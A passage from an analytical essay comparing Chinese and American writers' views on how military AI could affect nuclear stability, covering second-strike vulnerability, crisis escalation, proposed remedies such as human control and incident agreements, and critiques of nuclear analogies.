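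Horowitz thinks the effect of AI will also depend on how much people trust it. When a technology is new, people may trust it too much. In 2003, for example, American Patriot missile crews relied on a system that mistook friendly aircraft for enemies. After accidents or disappointments, people may trust a technology too little even as it improves. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles even when better ones were available. An officer who distrusted a good warning system might ignore it when it correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz expects that, with experience, people's trust will eventually match how well the technology performs, so AI could be dangerous at first and helpful later.

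He also predicts that the more confident a country is in its second strike, the fewer risks it will take with AI in its nuclear forces. Johnson similarly thought that China, North Korea and Pakistan would be more tempted to automate than the United States. If they are right, American efforts to find Chinese launchers could encourage the automation that Americans fear, and a more secure Chinese force would reduce the temptation.

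Horowitz warns that AI surveillance would become more dangerous if the technology advanced faster than most experts assume. To show how much experts disagree, he cites a 2017 survey in which respondents expected AI to need about 45 years on average to do mathematical research, with individual estimates ranging from about 15 to 85 years. AI was proving major open conjectures by 2026, earlier than even the shortest estimate. Expecting software to improve slowly is therefore a poor reason for confidence. Limits on batteries, underwater communication and missile flight times are better reasons, although AI may help engineers overcome some of them.

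The Pentagon's priorities suggest that AI is not about to take over American nuclear forces. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This counts against Ding and Jiang's impression that AI is spreading quickly into American nuclear forces. But it shouldn't greatly reassure Chinese planners, because intelligence analysis includes software that finds missile launchers.

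*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI-related proposals found none for a system to make nuclear decisions. The commentator worries more that AI will lead people to misjudge a rival or leave them too little time to think.

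The same commentary describes how Iranian crews in the recent war tried to fire hidden missiles before American drones found and destroyed them. This is a more recent test of Lieber and Press's argument than the hunt for Iraqi missiles in 1991, but it is only a partial guide to a war with China, which is much larger than Iran and has stronger air defences.

The AI Frontiers commentator thinks policymakers have come to treat a large lead in AI as all-or-nothing, unlike leads in older weapons. Germany launched 17 large warships between 1908 and 1912 to Britain's 29, yet it fought the British fleet to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China deters the United States with a far smaller nuclear arsenal. A president who believed that American AI was far ahead might think the United States was no longer vulnerable to retaliation, and could be dangerously wrong.

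### Four points of comparison

The answers below come from a few prominent works in each country and do not measure national opinion.

| Question | Chinese writers | US writers |
|---|---|---|
| What causes instability? | Often American superiority; sometimes unreliable AI | Speed, misplaced trust and rivalry; sometimes Chinese gains |
| Whose second strike is at risk? | Mainly China's, sometimes Russia's | China's and those of other weaker nuclear powers |
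| Does conventional AI calm or inflame a crisis? | Divided | More often inflames it, with some doubters |
| Which remedies do they favour? | Stronger Chinese forces, human control and international rules | An American lead, human control and confidence-building measures |

The dispute about causes matters because the causes determine whether a Chinese lead would be dangerous too. Ding and Jiang blame Washington's pursuit of absolute superiority, which suggests that a change in American policy would solve much of the problem. Horowitz places more emphasis on psychology and military organisation, which could cause accidents in any country. Lieber and Press are closer to the Chinese complaint, because they expect technology to widen the gap between strong and weak nuclear powers, but they think American restraint would do little to stop this trend.

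Huang combines the two explanations. He expects intelligent weapons to intensify nuclear arms races between countries generally, and to make the West more determined to expand the liberal international order. His warning that the leader in AI could exploit nuclear threats applies to China as well as the United States, so anyone who accepts it can't easily assume that a Chinese lead would be harmless.

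Chinese and US writers agree much more about whose weapons are at risk. Neither group thinks Chinese AI will soon expose America's submarines and missiles. Horowitz suggests that confidence in the American second strike may be one reason US officials sound unenthusiastic about using AI in the core of their nuclear system. That confidence makes it easier for Washington to support human control, since it would give up less than a country that feared losing its leaders in a sudden attack.

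Huang and Johnson draw opposite lessons about crises from China's seizure of an American underwater drone in 2016. Huang treats it as a sign that uncrewed vehicles make confrontations milder. Johnson sees it as a warning, because the two governments disagreed about the drone's legal status and had no settled rules for such incidents. Huang's reading fits this case better, since nobody died and China returned the drone after several days of diplomatic argument. Johnson's might have fit better if the drone had been following a submarine carrying nuclear missiles.

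Their views of conventional war differ in a similar way. Jia and Wang expect the threat to each side's bases and networks to deter both from fighting. Johnson thinks that once a war had started, the United States would have a strong incentive to attack China's mobile missiles and command systems early, and that China might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. Horowitz is less alarmed because countries already consider possible conventional defeat in their nuclear plans, but he finds this less reassuring where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems. Jia and Wang's argument is mainly about preventing a war, so it does little to address the danger Johnson describes.

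Chinese and US writers propose overlapping remedies, but these do little to address the main Chinese fear, that AI could make China's nuclear launchers easier to find. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Governments would share information about the systems they deploy, so that an accident was less likely to be mistaken for an attack. He also supports keeping humans in control of nuclear launches. This would reduce the risk of an automated launch, but as he explains, a country could promise it and still use AI to watch another country's nuclear forces.

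Ding and Jiang propose that all nuclear powers give up launch on warning. This would give leaders more time, but from the American side it has a similar gap, because it would not limit the size of China's arsenal. Horowitz sees another obstacle to cooperation, which is that information that makes a rival's AI safer may also make it more effective. He suggests sharing technology or good practice that improves safety without improving military performance, but admits that nobody knows how this would work technically.

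### Shared sources

Johnson, Horowitz and the Chinese scholars Su Ruolin and Jia Kai all cite Lieber and Press's 2017 article. Their agreement shows that its argument has spread, but adds little to the original evidence that nuclear forces are vulnerable.

Zhu and colleagues' review shows how heavily Chinese writers can draw on foreign work. Of the first 26 works they cite, only six are by Chinese authors. They cite one 2019 article by Johnson for three points: that AI may merely amplify existing weapons, that countries will race for quality instead of numbers, and that leaders who trust machines too much may escalate a crisis.

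Even their evidence that people exaggerate the danger comes from a US commission, which found that military staff could spend six months sharing data to get an AI system approved, then another six to twelve months persuading other departments to let it run. Such delays may slow the US military's adoption of AI, but they are weak evidence of how fast the PLA can adopt it.

Geist and Lohn's report supports both Cai's warning and Jia and Wang's doubts. Johnson also cites it when he warns that countries may compromise safety standards to gain an advantage. Jia and Wang are therefore using one of Johnson's own sources when they answer warnings like his with the report's points about data and deception. Much of what appears to be a Chinese disagreement is therefore about how to read American research.

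Jia and Wang also use American ideas in their argument about conventional war. The OODA loop comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. They cite a RAND study for Lanchester's square law and Scharre's book for the advantage of completing the loop first. Their optimistic conclusion is their own, and few of the American sources would lead a reader to it.

Chinese writers also borrow from American ones. Two of the PLA analysts whom Su and Yuan translated had borrowed from Johnson, who supports his account of Chinese fears partly with research on what Chinese analysts have written. A Chinese article could therefore repeat an American warning, and people in Washington could then cite the article as evidence of what China thinks. It might still be good evidence of that, since people can sincerely adopt a foreign idea, but it would not be independent evidence that the warning is correct.

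Horowitz finds that the debate about AI and strategic stability rests mainly on theory because there is little experience to test it against, and Zhu and colleagues find the same. This is a reason to be cautious about all these works.

### Each side's fear of the other's lead

Many American analysts fear that China is using AI to offset American strengths, while many Chinese writers describe China as struggling to keep up. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists five ways military AI could increase the risk of war. The first is that separate improvements in Chinese capabilities could combine to give China a military edge. The paper describes "intelligentization" as an attempt to gain an advantage over the United States, but notes that China would have to overcome serious obstacles at home and abroad.

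Both descriptions can be accurate, because China could trail the United States in military AI overall and still use it to threaten American ships and bases near Taiwan. American planners have good reason to focus on that local danger, while Chinese planners may pay more attention to America's better chips, wider experience and larger nuclear force.

Impressive civilian AI achievements have made people in both China and the United States worry about military weakness that the achievements didn't directly demonstrate. The fear of losing a lead can be as strong as the fear of being behind. Chinese military writers reacted this way to AlphaGo. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that exceeded American expectations, people in the United States called it a "Sputnik moment", according to the AI Frontiers commentary. The term refers to the 1957 Soviet satellite, which convinced many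 Americans that they were falling behind.

Chinese and US writers also give similar policy advice. CNAS recommends constraining China's military AI, keeping American military AI at the cutting edge, and negotiating measures to reduce the risks. Ding and Jiang recommend the same mix of competition and cooperation for China. Each programme looks balanced to the people proposing it, but the other country would notice the competitive measures most. The United States is better placed to carry out its programme because it can restrict China's access to advanced chips, whereas China has no comparable way to slow American AI.

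### Whether nuclear comparisons mislead

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University think both countries' writers rely too heavily on nuclear history. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Escaping the trap of the nuclear analogy", 2025), they note that many experts on AI and international security, including Horowitz and Geist, previously studied nuclear weapons, and argue that such experts easily carry over habits from that field.

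Su and Jia first object to treating AI and nuclear weapons as the same kind of revolutionary technology. The two aren't alike just because each may stand out from the other technologies of its time. Nuclear weapons need scarce materials and large facilities and are used mainly for war and deterrence, while AI spreads through open research and has many civilian uses. Regulators know what the danger from nuclear technology is but may not know where it is, whereas Su and Jia write that both regulators and developers may be unable to predict the danger from AI at all.

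Su and Jia also reject comparing US-China relations to the Cold War. The American and Soviet economies were largely separate, whereas China and the United States depend on each other for trade, technology and supplies. A two-country model also leaves out other governments, companies and international organisations. Su and Jia think the comparison encourages people to see competition as something one country must win, and they accuse American hawks of deliberately using it to build support for tougher policies.

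Chinese authors make the same comparisons. Cai opens her chapter by noting that some people call AI and unmanned vehicles a "second nuclear weapon", and suggests AI may already be driving a new cold war. Su and Jia's criticism therefore applies to some Chinese warnings as well as American talk of a race.

The criticism works best against proposals to control AI by copying nuclear institutions. Su and Jia mention Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who wanted to draw on nuclear arms control to prevent an AI arms race, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who called for an AI regulator similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. They say Guterres took up Kissinger and Allison's idea, but he spoke in July 2023, and the Kissinger and Allison article they cite appeared that October. Su and Jia's practical objection is sound, since software is much harder to inspect than uranium.

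Su and Jia go too far when they suggest that DeepSeek's openly available models show that American technology controls are ineffective. Those models show that controls cannot keep software from spreading. Advanced chips are easier to control because few companies can make them, and China is still short of them.

The argument is weakest against the fear that AI could expose Chinese missiles. In that case the missiles are the targets, so Lieber and Press, Ding and Jiang, and Horowitz can study whether second-strike forces would survive without assuming that AI itself resembles a bomb. Su and Jia acknowledge that this concern naturally connects AI with nuclear strategy. Trade between China and the United States might make both governments less willing to fight, but it wouldn't affect how easily AI could find missile launchers.

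Some Cold War measures also remain useful despite the differences. The Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced the danger of misunderstandings between ships without requiring either navy to give up its technology. Horowitz's version for autonomous systems would work in much the same way, without counting algorithms or controlling who had them. It would be harder to apply than the original, because an officer who sees a ship change course can't tell whether a person or a program gave the order.
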